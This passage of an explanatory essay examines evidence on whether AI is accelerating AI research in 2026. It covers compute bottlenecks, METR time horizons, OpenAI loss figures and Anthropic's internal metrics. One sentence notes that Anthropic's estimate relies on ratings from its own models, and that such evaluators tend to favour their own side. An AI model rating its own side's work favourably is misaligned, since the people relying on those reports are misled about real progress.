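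The model includes the chips that supply labour but omits the chips that researchers need for experiments. Suppose AI increases research labour a hundredfold while the compute for experiments stays fixed, and the two matter equally at the start. If labour can fully replace compute, research output rises about 50-fold. If labour can only partly replace compute, output might rise tenfold (the square root of 100). If every idea needs a fixed amount of labour followed by a fixed amount of waiting for compute, output less than doubles. This last case follows Amdahl's law, with experiments as the bottleneck instead of the check.

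Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from data on AI companies which of these cases is closest to reality, but their two models gave conflicting results. In one, labour readily replaces compute. In the other, which accounts for how large frontier experiments have become, extra labour is worth little without extra compute.

Newer evidence counts against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic even though compute growth didn't accelerate. If compute were already a strict limit, the extra labour would have made little difference. But Davidson still finds it plausible that compute will become the limit later, and that some algorithms can only be discovered by training larger models. He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster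 even if it never sets off an accelerating loop.

OpenAI's researchers seem to think that losing a given share of their team's compute would hurt more than losing the same share of its staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that when the company asked them what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30% of the team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August 2026, but coding agents and compute had both become more plentiful by then, so it's unclear which was responsible.

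### Speeds measured in 2026

A loop only has to rank its successors, but estimating its speed also requires a scale, and the choice of scale can change the answer. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, where every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A steady gain of 100 points a year can correctly be described as linear in Elo or as exponential in the odds, which multiply by about 1.8 every year.

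METR measures a task's length by the time skilled people need for it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold a year. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. In METR's original trend, for 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year.

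Kinniment and colleagues also warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure. One difficulty is that models fail fewer and fewer of the available tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose estimated horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. Adding harder tasks is expensive, since timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

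The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that scales every horizon equally leaves the growth rate unchanged. But if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, the growth rate could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

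OpenAI has published a different measure, the pretraining loss introduced earlier. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics, measured on the company's own code. If these losses use natural logarithms, the models typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. METR calculated from OpenAI's record that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

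That doesn't mean AI is improving seven times faster. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although their releases were almost three years apart. Models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining, and this loss doesn't reflect those gains. The slow earlier period therefore makes the recent fall look more dramatic. Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts it, but notes that the amount of test data was small. OpenAI also expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in ability as the loss approaches its unknown minimum.

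Anthropic's figures for code show even faster growth. Anthropic reported that code per engineer had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026 and more than 45-fold by the third, and Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and evaluators of this kind tend to favour their own side.

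More code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally faster research. Kwa, a METR researcher, modelled what the eightfold rise in code might imply, and a reader of the post pointed out that if engineers had spent half their time on other work, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, even instant coding would only double the amount of code. Faster coding alone therefore couldn't explain the eightfold rise. AI may have sped up the other work as well, or engineers may be testing many more ideas because code is quicker to write, without finding good ones more often.

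METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself in an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

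Staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, this gain and a doubling of progress could both be right if about 45% of the research process ran no faster than before. Staff may also overestimate their productivity, and the doubling is an average over a year in which the models were usually weaker. METR reported no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

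Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The result depends heavily on the internal models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. METR's estimate is still the best available, since it comes from people who saw the evidence and whose conclusions Anthropic couldn't veto. But its factor of about two is far below the 45 suggested by the code figures, so anyone who relied on those figures would overestimate the speed.

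### Whether progress is fastest where the measure is clear

Measured progress seems to be fastest where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's newest tests also include work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when AI models designed evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

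Progress also looks slower in everyday research. OpenAI estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It acknowledges that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. An agent that succeeds about half the time on tasks of two to four hours has a horizon far below the 27 hours that METR measured, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks favour neat tasks and overstate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

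*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports an August experiment in which agents worked by themselves on the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of credits and computing. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. More compute would probably not have helped, since both agents stopped with over half their credits for AI models unspent. They had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after tests on poor or made-up data. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them, but the agents' decisions seem to have been a bigger problem than their speed.

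But ease of checking can't explain the whole pattern. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test that is also scored automatically, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch suggests that companies haven't aimed recent training at that kind of task. At OpenAI, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models, even though code is usually easier to test. A clear measure lets developers train a model on a task, but they still have to decide to do so, and the task may be hard for other reasons.

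We are also more likely to notice fast progress when we can measure it. If a model got much better at choosing research questions, no public chart would show it, and METR's staff might need years to find out. Progress on vague goals therefore looks slow partly because AI does improve more slowly at them, and partly because the tests miss some of the improvement.

Compute is another possible explanation for rapid gains. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI attributes the steep recent fall in its loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different companies and measures, but OpenAI's account makes it risky to treat every rapid gain as a sign that the loop is closing.

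People also still supply much of the direction. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this lead for long.
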